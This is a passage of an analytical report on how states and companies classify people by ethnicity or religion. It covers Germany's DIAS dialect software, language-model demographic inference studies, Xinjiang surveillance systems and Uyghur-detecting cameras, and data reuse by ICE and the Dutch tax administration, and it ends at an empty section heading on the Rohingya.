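Germany's migration office, the BAMF, has used the Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS) since 2017 for asylum seekers whose identity papers are missing or doubtful. *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes the procedure. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes. DIAS compares the recording with statistical models of each dialect and returns probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. It covers five Arabic dialects as well as Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran. The office dropped Pashto in April 2023.

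Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* cites government figures showing that DIAS correctly recognised 80% of Arabic dialects in 2017 and 87% in 2023, and 75% of other languages in 2022. Manzotti concludes that it is wrong for around 20% of applicants. This is about right as an overall estimate, since the latest figures imply error rates of 13% for Arabic and 25% for other languages.

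Even an error rate of 13% matters if most applicants are honest. If 95 out of 100 people who say they are Syrian are telling the truth, DIAS would give the wrong result for about 12 of them, more than twice the number who are lying.

A correct dialect label may still point to the wrong country. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so the label cannot distinguish a Syrian from a Jordanian. In eastern Syria, many people speak dialects closer to Iraqi Arabic, so a DIAS result could contradict a truthful applicant's account even if it classified the speech correctly. Someone who has spent years in other countries on the way to Germany may also have picked up features of several dialects. Manzotti adds that speech reflects where a person grew up and lived, not their legal nationality.

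In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, the linguist Mark Liberman says there is no well-defined difference between a language and a dialect. He calls trying to separate spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto sharply "probably pretty much hopeless". Liberman directs the consortium that supplies most of the BAMF's training data, but says he is no expert on Persian languages. His doubt seems strongest for Iranian Persian and Dari, which form a continuum, and weaker for Pashto, which is a separate language.

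DIAS is designed to indicate a speaker's region of origin, not their ethnicity or religion. But the same method can work as a proxy for either where ethnic or religious groups in the same place speak differently. Maitra (2026), in *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities*, expects a tool under development in Maharashtra to work as such a proxy, because Bengali Muslims who are Indian citizens often sound like Bangladeshis.

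### Text, purchases and location

Researchers were predicting ethnicity and religion from behaviour well before language models. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted personal traits from the Facebook "Likes" of 58,000 users. Their model's AUC was 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans and 0.82 for telling Christians from Muslims. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

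Shopping data is somewhat less revealing. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) predicted race from the purchases of 4,248 US customers, sorted into 1,619 product categories. The AUC was 0.81 for identifying Black customers, 0.79 for white customers and 0.76 for Asian customers. No single product was enough to identify a customer's race. Customers who bought pickles, for example, were only slightly more likely to be white. Accuracy was still rising when the last categories were added, so a large retailer could probably do better.

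Current language models are surprisingly bad at classifying people from small amounts of text. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three models to infer users' traits from individual posts on Twitter/X. Claude's guesses about race were 79% accurate, but 79% of the users were white, so labelling everyone white would have scored the same. It correctly identified 96% of white users, 17% of Black users and 22% of Hispanic users. The other two models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini, refused to answer for most posts.

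One conversation with a chatbot is not much more informative. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.6 thousands of real conversations. It correctly identified the user's ethnicity 68.4% of the time and religion 58.8% of the time. Always guessing the largest group would have been right 73.2% and 59.9% of the time, respectively. The researchers switched off the model's extended reasoning to save computing costs, which may have lowered its accuracy.

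Longer records appear to reveal more. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) obtained the ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories of 212 people in India. They removed ChatGPT messages in which users stated their religion, ethnicity or similar facts, then had the model Llama 3.3 infer religion from what remained. Its weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.71 on ChatGPT histories, 0.75 on Google searches and 0.83 on YouTube searches.

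The first of these scores is less impressive than it looks, because a program that labelled everybody Hindu would also score 0.71 if 80% of the sample were Hindu, roughly the share in India as a whole. The YouTube result probably reflects real inference, perhaps because people search for devotional songs and sermons. Zaman and Garimella also asked participants about caste, but did not test whether the model could infer it because they did not want to legitimise caste profiling.

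The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. In a larger sample from four countries, it failed to place about half of the Pakistani users in Pakistan, and often took fluent English or technical skill as a sign that someone was American or British. Much simpler methods can also find some signal in text. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026), basic classifiers trained on Reddit comments often beat a naive guess about traits such as country of origin.

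In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), 465 Americans let an app send their contacts, calendar entries, location and ten photographs to language models, which returned five inferences about each person. About 4.5% of the inferences concerned religion. In one case, the model concluded that a user was probably Mormon because the contact list included a term the church commonly uses. Participants rated 48.8% of all inferences fully accurate. The study does not show how many people's religion the system could find, because the models selected which inferences to present.

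There is less evidence on inference from movement alone. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) calls inferring personal attributes from movement data "relatively underdeveloped". But inferring religion hardly requires a model when a phone is at a mosque every Friday. Radway and colleagues cite the data broker Gravy Analytics, which US regulators penalised in 2024 for selling location data without consent, including visits to places of worship.

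### Why deleting the category may change little

All of these methods use proxies. Let *G* be a person's group and *X* everything else in the file. Deleting *G* leaves

P(*G* | *X*)

which is the probability of each group given the remaining data. If this probability is close to 0 or 1 for most people, anyone who knows how *X* relates to *G* can restore most of the deleted column. They could learn the relationship from an old file or a small survey, or use a language model that has already absorbed it. If the probability stays close to the group's share of the population, deletion works.

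Checking each remaining item separately is not enough. Imagine a region with 500 people from group A and 500 from group B. On the coast, A mostly keep shops and B mostly farm, while inland it is the other way round:

| Home and occupation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coast, shopkeeper | 225 | 25 |
| Coast, farmer | 25 | 225 |
| Inland, shopkeeper | 25 | 225 |
| Inland, farmer | 225 | 25 |

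Half of the people on the coast belong to group A, and so do half of the shopkeepers. Knowing only whether someone lives on the coast, or only whether they keep a shop, is no better than a coin toss for guessing their group, but someone who knows both can identify the group correctly for 90% of people. An official who removed every column correlated with ethnicity would leave both columns in the file.

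More often, each proxy reveals a little and the evidence accumulates. Suppose 30% of a minority buy a certain product, compared with 20% of everyone else. A purchase then multiplies the odds that the buyer belongs to the minority by 1.5. Buying ten such products multiplies the odds by about 58, provided that, within each group, buying one doesn't make buying the others more or less likely. If the minority is 10% of the population, someone who bought all ten has about an 86% chance of belonging to it. Real purchases are correlated and few people would buy all ten, but a retailer has hundreds of products to work with.

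### Unequal treatment without a label

A system can treat groups differently without predicting anyone's group. In their main experiment, Pagan and colleagues repeatedly had the three models recommend ten posts from a pool of 100, without giving them any information about the authors. Black authors' share of the recommended posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the rest, a large gap for a group that made up only 8.6% of the authors.

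The models favoured long, negative posts about news and social issues, which some groups write more of than others. Such posts made up 49% of posts by authors aged 65 and over and 15% of posts by those under 25, so favouring news in effect favours older people. Adding engagement figures and giving the models each author's race raised the average gap for Black authors only slightly, from 2.1 to 2.4 points. Claude could rarely identify Black authors when asked to, so recognising race was probably not the main cause of the gap. Differences in topic, length and style statistically accounted for the gap in two of the three models, but not in Claude.

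Such effects can also be small. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models for salary advice after different conversations. Where groups of users differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $360, while individual conversations could change the answer by up to $20,000. The conversation's topic predicted the advice better than the user's ethnicity or religion did.

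A system that only ranks posts or sets salaries is less useful for persecution than one that predicts ethnicity, because it cannot produce a list of a minority's members. But it can still treat ethnic groups unequally, and a ban on inferring ethnicity would not prevent this. An inspector who searched the software for ethnic labels would find none. Detecting the disparity requires comparing outcomes for people whose ethnicity is known, which Pagan and colleagues could do because the people who wrote the posts had answered a survey. The absence of a label also doesn't prove good intentions, since officials can deliberately choose a proxy that they know will affect a particular group.

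### From test results to field use

An experimenter usually chooses the groups, the photographs and the share of each group in the sample. A street camera records people in profile, in poor light or wearing hats, and some of them belong to groups the classifier has no category for. The 78% from Dalian is therefore not an estimate of how often a camera in a Chinese city would be right.

Classification could also be more accurate in the field than in the laboratory, because a police force can combine a face with a name, an address and earlier sightings, while most experiments test one input at a time. Radway and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because their app sent only ten photographs and the phone's current location. A low score in a test is therefore weak evidence that a state with more data would also do poorly.

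An accuracy figure also does not show how officials use the result. The German government says that DIAS gives only an indication of origin and can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's account. But officials receive the report before they interview the applicant, and use it to prepare their questions. AlgorithmWatch reports that the software's results have strongly influenced some cases. According to Verfassungsblog, the BAMF cannot say precisely how much the report affects decisions, and does not properly train staff in the software's limits.

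A better test of DIAS would follow applicants whose origin was later established by other evidence. It would count how often the software had contradicted a true account and how often the office then rejected the claim. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in June 2026.

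## Leaked and public documents: ethnic classification in Chinese policing

Chinese police rarely publish evaluations of their surveillance software. Most of what outsiders know about how it sorts people by ethnicity comes from leaks and from documents that companies put online, then often deleted after reporters asked about them. The richest material concerns Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Since late 2016, the government has held an estimated one million of them in "political education" camps.

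### Where the documents come from

The best evidence is a police app that the advocacy group Human Rights Watch obtained in early 2018. Officials use it to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), one of Xinjiang's main surveillance systems. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app to find its forms, menus and instructions. The app's digital certificate matched that of another app from the same developer, and a person who knew the app recognised the screenshots. The app is stronger evidence than a brochure because officials worked with it. But the researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they saw only blank forms. The central system that flags people remained "largely a black box".

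A leaked spreadsheet, the Aksu List, fills part of that gap. It names more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture and gives reasons for detaining them. Radio Free Asia obtained it from an anonymous source in Xinjiang, and Human Rights Watch (2020) checked it. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 people on it as immediate relatives. Researchers also called a foreign phone number from one woman's entry, and her sister answered. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers also appeared on a public court blacklist, but this is weaker evidence because a forger could have copied them from there. The list is probably genuine. Its main limitation is that it includes only people officials had already detained.

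The most widely covered leak came from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. An Associated Press investigation, published by Fortune (2025), describes a campaign of "targeting, tracking and grading virtually the entire native Uyghur population". According to The Independent, reporters used Landasoft's internal emails and a database, and checked them against phone numbers and public records. Staff have less reason to exaggerate in internal emails than in sales material.

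The evidence on cameras is mostly commercial. A tender shows what a police force wanted to buy, a manual shows what a company offered, and code shows which labels programmers built in. All three could exist even if the camera never sent an alert. IPVM brought many of these documents to light. The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023) describes it as a niche outlet for the surveillance industry that later produced scoops with major newspapers. IPVM is openly hostile to the manufacturers, so the screenshots it usually publishes are better evidence than its commentary.

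### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the IJOP. The system collects data on everyone in Xinjiang. Its sources include cameras, some with facial recognition, and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints have "data doors" that secretly read the identifying numbers of people's phones. Since July 2016, petrol stations have had to make drivers swipe an identity card before filling up. The system also draws on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials enter further details, such as each resident's height, blood type and political affiliation, during home visits that families apparently cannot refuse. The app links all of this to the person's national identity number.

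Most of the flagging that Human Rights Watch could reconstruct follows simple "if a, then b" rules. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the system prompts an officer to find out why. It does the same when a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, when a phone drops off the network, or when someone's relative gets a new phone number. The app also lists 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who seldom use their front door, people who have stopped using a smartphone, and people who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Using any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp, also counts as suspicious. The rules in the app need very little AI, but CETC had announced a big-data programme to predict terrorism, and the central system may contain statistical models that no outsider has seen.

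A flag reaches an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". For unusual electricity use, the officer asks the person for an explanation and picks a reason from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation and farming. Other missions include instructions to search the person's phone, or to record their bank account and relatives. The officer then reports whether the case needs further investigation. When the system recognises someone on its lists at a checkpoint, the code allows three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, which gives them a reason to respond.

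The system flagged one woman on the Aksu List, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from her sister's foreign number in March 2017. Police detained Ms. T, and her sister later heard that she was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list, but did not accuse any of them of violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because of something a relative had done, such as downloading banned material.

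Some people who were not in detention still could not move around normally. One man told Human Rights Watch that after his release from a detention centre, an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall. Police advised him to avoid public places.

Officials also used the data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to pick politically reliable people for a programme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 describes another IJOP, worth nearly $43 million, in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority, but it is unclear how police there use the system.

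### Ethnicity from the record, religion from behaviour

Police who know a person's identity number do not need a model to determine that person's ethnicity, because the identity card already records it. The IJOP app does not seem to rely much on ethnicity. Human Rights Watch found that, apart from some religious activities, most of the behaviour the app flags is unrelated to ethnicity or religion.

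Human Rights Watch is confident that all 2,000 detainees on the list were Uyghur. Uyghurs make up about 80% of residents in the part of Aksu that the list appears to cover, so if officials had detained people there without regard to ethnicity, about 400 of the detainees would have belonged to other groups. One possible reason for the disparity is that some rules, such as those on calls to Turkey or study of the Quran, would mostly catch Uyghurs however they were worded. Officials may also have cleared Han Chinese whom the system had flagged, or held them elsewhere. The list does not show which of these reasons applies.

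Religion is harder for the police to look up, because the card has no entry for it. One page of the app has a field for officials to enter a person's religious status, which makes it an ascribed category. Police also infer religion from conduct. The Aksu List gives reasons for detention such as reciting the Quran, wearing a veil or a long beard, and going to Mecca without state permission, which come close to direct observation of religious practice. Human Rights Watch also counts two other reasons on the list, having too many children and marrying below the legal age, as forms of Islamic practice. These are much looser proxies, since people of any religion or none do both. One man's entry cites his study of the Quran in the mid-1980s and his wife's veil in the early 2000s, so a rule against storing anyone's religion would not have protected him.

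### Cameras that pick out Uyghurs

Several Chinese companies have offered software that infers from a face whether a passer-by is Uyghur. The result is a guess, but it would give police an ethnic category for a stranger in a crowd without an identity card check.

| Company | Document | Date | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Megvii | Report on a joint test | 8 January 2018 | "Uyghur alarm" (passed) |
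| Hikvision | Web page for a camera | April 2019, deleted that November | Tells Uyghurs from Han, "no less than 90%" accurate |
| Dahua | Code for software developers | Found November 2020 | Label for Uyghur ethnicity |
| Dahua | Guide to a police platform | Made public February 2021 | "Real-time warning for Uighurs" |

According to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), IPVM found the test report on Huawei's website, and Huawei deleted it after IPVM asked for comment. Biometric Update, citing The Washington Post, reports that both companies acknowledged the document. Huawei called it "simply a test" that had not been put to real-world use, and Megvii said it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups. Huawei's reply is plausible, because such tests only check that one company's software runs on another's equipment, but Megvii's is hard to reconcile with a function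 named after one ethnic group.

Ethnicity detection also had to be developed separately from ordinary face recognition. Healy (2021) testified for IPVM to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that developers would need thousands of hand-selected Uyghur faces. General image models now let an operator attempt the task without such a collection, though their accuracy varies greatly.

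Hikvision gave IPVM no explanation in 2019. It later told the Danish newspaper Politiken that its recognition function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and that a firmware update had removed the function. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* counters that the company offered no proof and that its own web page had named Uyghurs. Hikvision may have meant an older function that sorted people only as minority or non-minority. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) contradicts the company's claim that it had stopped. Hikvision denies involvement in human rights abuses.

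Dahua removed its code after an engineer drew attention to it, and said it sold no products with "ethnicity-focused" recognition. The Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021) then published details of the police guide, which also offered warnings for "non-local Uighurs". Where a person is registered cannot be read from their face, so these warnings would presumably also need police records. Dahua did not respond to the newspaper, which could not establish whether anyone had used these features. In 2022, according to Biometric Update, Dahua told IPVM that similar wording in its documentation was an error.

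IPVM's *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API* covers another Dahua document, a guide to a security platform for housing estates. The guide's example of a resident is a Uyghur man whose religion is Islam. A camera cannot detect religion, so the example appears to show a form that someone fills in, though it could easily be misread as evidence of face classification.

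#### Tenders, accuracy and use

Chinese government bodies sought such software. IPVM found 12 government projects from January 2018 to October 2019 that required Uyghur recognition. All were outside Xinjiang, in places as far apart as Gansu and Beijing, and one of the buyers was a court. A 2017 draft government guideline also included the function but required only 70% accuracy. IPVM could not find the final version.

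Accuracy of 70% would be close to useless in most Chinese cities. In a city where one passer-by in 1,000 is Uyghur, a camera might recognise 70% of Uyghurs and wrongly flag 30% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, it would flag 70 Uyghurs and 29,970 others, or about 428 false alarms for each correct one. If Hikvision's advertised 90% applied to both groups, there would still be 111 false alarms for each correct one. Officers would soon ignore such alarms unless the operator set a much stricter threshold or used the software only to narrow a search of stored footage.

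The best evidence of use comes from an April 2019 New York Times investigation, which reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had screened faces about 500,000 times in one month to check whether people were Uyghur. This proves that a police force ran the software, but not that officers stopped anyone because of it.

### The government's account

The Chinese government presents its close surveillance of Xinjiang as a response to terrorism. The region had seen serious violence, including a deadly bombing at a market in Urumqi in 2014. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Officials claim their systems target terrorists "with precision". They describe the camps as vocational training centres, according to an AFP report in the Oudtshoorn Courant (2020), a South African newspaper.

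China's foreign ministry called IPVM's report on Huawei and Megvii "purely slander". The ministry said that American and European countries also use such technology and that China's measures were "not targeting any particular ethnic groups".

The comparison with other countries is fair for face recognition in general, but not for an alarm meant to go off only for Uyghurs. The denial also conflicts with the tenders, in which Chinese government bodies explicitly asked for Uyghur recognition. As for precision, officials gave reasons other than terrorism or extremism for about 90% of the people on the Aksu List.

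### Newer evidence

More recent reports are mainly about language. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes state-funded work on language models that can follow public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the Australian government set up, published the report, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for the study. According to the report, commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek, handle these languages poorly because there are too few speakers to make the investment worthwhile. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, the largest of the four groups, and 1.7 million Koreans, the smallest. Some members of each group do not know its language.

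Much of this work takes place at a laboratory that the education ministry established at Minzu University in Beijing in 2023. The laboratory's website describes plans for a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would analyse text, pictures and video, follow topics and sentiment, and issue early warnings. The platform would cover minority regions in China and foreign countries along the Belt and Road trade routes. The website is good evidence of intent, since the laboratory has no reason to invent an aim that embarrasses it abroad. It is weaker evidence of what the platform can do, because researchers who depend on state grants have an incentive to promise a lot.

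Such a system would not need to classify anyone by ethnicity, because language already works as a proxy. It would miss Uyghurs who write in Chinese, but existing censorship software already processes Chinese. The laboratory describes the analysis of opinion in minority languages as vital to "national stability and ethnic unity", so it treats what minorities write as a particular security problem. A defender could say that the new models only extend to minorities the monitoring that everyone else already faces, but the laboratory's explanation goes further than that.

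Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reports that China announced a language model for Tibetan in November 2025. The launch alone is not evidence of surveillance, because such a model also has ordinary uses, such as translation. OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* is an entry in a database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated text, based on press coverage of the Australian study, treats the monitoring of minority languages as ongoing, but Ryan and colleagues write only that China is developing such systems and "in some cases already testing" them.

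One case also hints at tools that would use recorded categories. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would have compared transport bookings with police records to give early warning when certain people planned to travel. OpenAI banned the account but could not confirm whether anyone had built or used the tool.

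China's national online identity scheme could make such matching easier. Under rules in force since July 2025, people can submit their identity details and a face scan to a state platform to get a digital credential, which they can use to log in to websites. The state can trace each credential to an identity number, and from there to the holder's recorded ethnicity. The scheme's design makes this possible, but is not evidence that officials have done it. OECD's *China Implements National AI-Driven Digital Identity System, Raising Surveillance Concerns* describes the scheme as compulsory for all internet users, but the published rules make it voluntary. The entry is also a poor source because its AI-generated explanation is about a different subject, hackers who might attack infrastructure.

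It is unclear whether police standards still call for ethnicity recognition. Biometric Update reports that IPVM found a code for ethnicity in a 2017 surveillance standard, and skin colour categories in a face recognition standard that was due to take effect in May 2021. An ethnicity code lets police systems store and exchange a person's ethnicity, but does not by itself require cameras to estimate it. A lack of newer tenders would not show that police had dropped the requirement, because tender documents often stay online only for a limited time.

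### Error rates, officers' decisions and the alternative

None of these documents gives an error rate for the IJOP. Calculating one would require a list of everyone the system flagged, including people officials left alone, and an independent way to tell who was dangerous. It is unclear what would count as an error for a category like "generally untrustworthy", which appears on the Aksu List. An ethnicity alert is easier to test, because police could compare each guess with the ethnicity on the person's identity card, but they have not published any such comparison.

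Evidence on how often officials acted on a flag is patchy. One leaked police bulletin, part of the China Cables that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, covers a single week in June 2017. That week, the IJOP identified 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two thirds of those identified.

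That rate probably did not last. In mid-2019 an official told Human Rights Watch that colleagues had stopped taking the checks seriously. They would ask a villager a leading question, such as whether he had been working in the fields, and record that everything was fine. This is only one person's account, but the app's feedback forms include a decision on each case, so the police presumably have the figures.

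The same official said that local authorities had arrest quotas and that officers filled them with drunkards, lazy people and neighbours who argued, so a government with such quotas can fill its camps without software. Maya Wang, Human Rights Watch's China researcher, has said that technology is "turbocharging" the repression, but has also called predictive policing a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for it. If the software only makes the repression look scientific, the government would have detained about as many people without it, though perhaps not the same people. For example, a village official working from memory might well have picked a man with a long beard, but probably would not have known about Ms. T's four phone calls.

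Even with the software, the campaign needed a lot of labour. Since 2014 Xinjiang has sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and these officials supplied much of the data in the IJOP. To measure what the software added, a researcher could compare detentions in counties that received it early with those in similar counties that received it later. The police have not released the dates or detention figures needed for this comparison.

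## Case reports: data collected for one purpose and used to sort people for another

Police in Xinjiang collected data in order to watch people. Elsewhere, officials have often sorted people with data that somebody gathered for another reason, such as paying doctors or handing out food. This is function creep, and data can reach the new use by at least four routes:

| Route | Case | First purpose | Later use |
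|---|---|---|---|
| Linking databases | US Medicaid records | Health insurance | Finding people to deport |
| A neutral-looking risk variable | Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits | Checking who qualifies | Choosing whom to check for fraud |
| Transfer to another government | Registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh | Aid and identity papers | Myanmar's decisions on who may return |
| Capture by a successor regime | Afghan biometric and payroll records | Security checks and wages | Finding former soldiers and officials (mostly feared) |

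Only the Rohingya case concerns an ethnic group directly. In the others, officials sorted people by immigration status, nationality or former employer, which can be proxies for ethnicity.

### Linking databases: Medicaid and ELITE

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, needs a current address for everyone it covers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a longstanding policy of not using this data to enforce immigration law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* summarises a lawsuit claiming that, in June 2025, health officials secretly gave Medicaid records to ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Some officials objected internally. In July, the health department and DHS signed an agreement that gave ICE direct access to databases on more than 78 million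 people.

ICE has a tool that makes such addresses easy to use. 404 Media's *ELITE*, based on internal documents and an ICE official's sworn testimony, describes an app from the data company Palantir that shows potential deportation targets on a map. An agent can open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for the person's address. A high score is not evidence that the person is deportable. The addresses come from several sources, including the health department. 404 Media later published a version of the user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

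ICE uses the map to find places where many possible targets live. People from the same country often live near one another, so agents who go where the map shows the most targets will also meet many citizens and legal residents of the same background. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir also has a $30 million contract to build ICE a platform called ImmigrationOS. Neither Palantir nor DHS answered Fortune's questions about how ICE uses ELITE.

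#### What the court allowed, and what officials sent

California and 21 other states are suing to stop the transfers. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria blocked ICE from using those states' Medicaid data, because the departments had dropped the old policy without explaining why. The departments then wrote explanations. ICE argued that federal law entitles DHS to information from any other agency on the identity and location of foreigners. It also argued that foreigners generally have to give DHS their address anyway, so those in the country unlawfully had little claim to confidentiality.

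Chhabria mostly accepted this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (29 December 2025) let ICE receive five items about people unlawfully in the country: citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. It barred everything else, including medical records and any data on citizens or permanent residents. Government lawyers had told Chhabria at a hearing that ICE could not obtain citizens' data, but later wrote in a brief that the policy did not rule it out.

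Nine days after the order, health officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Drawing mostly on the government's court filings, Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that ICE passed the file to Palantir. After officials admitted the error, the judge paused the sharing in late May, and ICE was supposed to delete the data. The health agency then sent the same file again by mistake. ICE said it had deleted this second copy without using it, but a wider search the next day found that half a dozen users still had the January version.

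An ICE official told the court that the searches had shown how hard it was to be sure of finding every version of the file. When the states asked how the government had made sure Palantir deleted its copy, the answer was that staff had sent the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and then deleted it from the chat. Even if all these mistakes were honest, they are strong evidence that a court order limiting a transfer is hard to enforce once copies exist.

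On 3 September 2026 Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas (Becker's, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). He left open how the order applies to people with other temporary forms of protection, and told the two sides to work out an agreement. Other judges have reached different results. One in New York refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' information with DHS, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). In June, another temporarily stopped Tennessee from reporting hundreds of sick and disabled immigrant children to immigration authorities (ABC News, *Judge blocks Tennessee from reporting sick children to immigration authorities, for now*, 2026).

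Health records may not be ELITE's only input. Kimery (2026), in *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*, reports that ICE documents show plans to add voter data enriched with other information. Dasanaike's experiments used the same kind of file to infer ethnicity, although the ICE plans show no sign of an intention to do that.

### Linking databases in the street: Mobile Fortify

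Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan a stranger's face or fingerprints and search several DHS databases. One of these databases comes from the system that checks travellers' faces at ports of entry. US citizens can decline the face scan at an airport, but Biometric Update reports that nobody can decline a scan by the app, and that DHS keeps the images for 15 years even if the person is a citizen. According to a lawsuit, the app launched around June 2025 and agents have used it more than 100,000 times since then.

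Agents usually do not know a stranger's immigration status before the scan, so they must choose whom to scan on some other basis. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that this basis is often race. They describe agents profiling residents by race and recording citizens along with immigrants in Minnesota, where an operation in early 2026 led to about 4,000 arrests. If they are right, use of the app depends on a racial category that an agent assigns at a glance, even though the software never predicts race. They also argue that the technology makes more errors on dark-skinned faces, but their support for this is weaker, because the 2018 study they cite tested software that guessed people's gender rather than software that matched faces to names.

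DHS says it uses the app lawfully. Illinois and Chicago argue that the law allows agents to collect biometrics inside the country only after removal proceedings have begun. Their lawsuit, filed in January 2026, is mainly about the Border Patrol's conduct in Chicago, and the government has asked the court to dismiss it. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* shows no relief for the plaintiffs as of 1 November and a ruling on dismissal due on 17 November.

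Face scanning may be spreading to more agencies and more targets. In June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to offer a face-scanning app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Rivera, Markoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* that agents have scanned teenagers outside an Illinois high school. A federal lawsuit filed in July, *Complaint* (2026), alleges that DHS withdrew its 2023 directive on facial recognition and now collects information on protesters and legal observers. If that is true, a tool for finding immigrants is also being used to watch the government's critics.

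### A neutral-looking variable: nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare benefit. It had a lawful reason to know applicants' nationality, since foreigners qualify only if they live in the country legally. From 2013 it used a self-learning model that gave each application a risk score, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff could not see why a particular application had received a high score.

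The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated and published its findings in July 2020. It found three violations:

- The administration still held the second nationalities of 1.4 million Dutch citizens in May 2018, although it should have deleted them in January 2014.
- It used nationality as an indicator in the risk model.
- It used nationality to look for organised fraud. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian applicants, for example, staff searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality, about 6,000 people.

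The administration argued that nationality mattered because entitlement depended on it. The regulator replied that the administration could have checked whether a person had legal residence, as the law requires, without treating foreigners as more likely to commit fraud. It called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million.

Nationality is a rough proxy for ethnicity. The model's indicator distinguished only citizens from non-citizens, so it would not have identified a Dutch citizen of Turkish descent. The stored second nationalities could have identified many such citizens, so it mattered that nobody had deleted them.

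The algorithm helps explain who came under suspicion in the scandal, but much less why the consequences were so severe. Officials ordered parents to repay years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature, because they followed a harsh reading of the law that the courts upheld for years. Some of the worst-known cases began with investigations of whole childminding agencies and had nothing to do with a risk score. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and in 2022 it acknowledged institutional racism in the tax administration.

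### Transfer to another government: the Rohingya files

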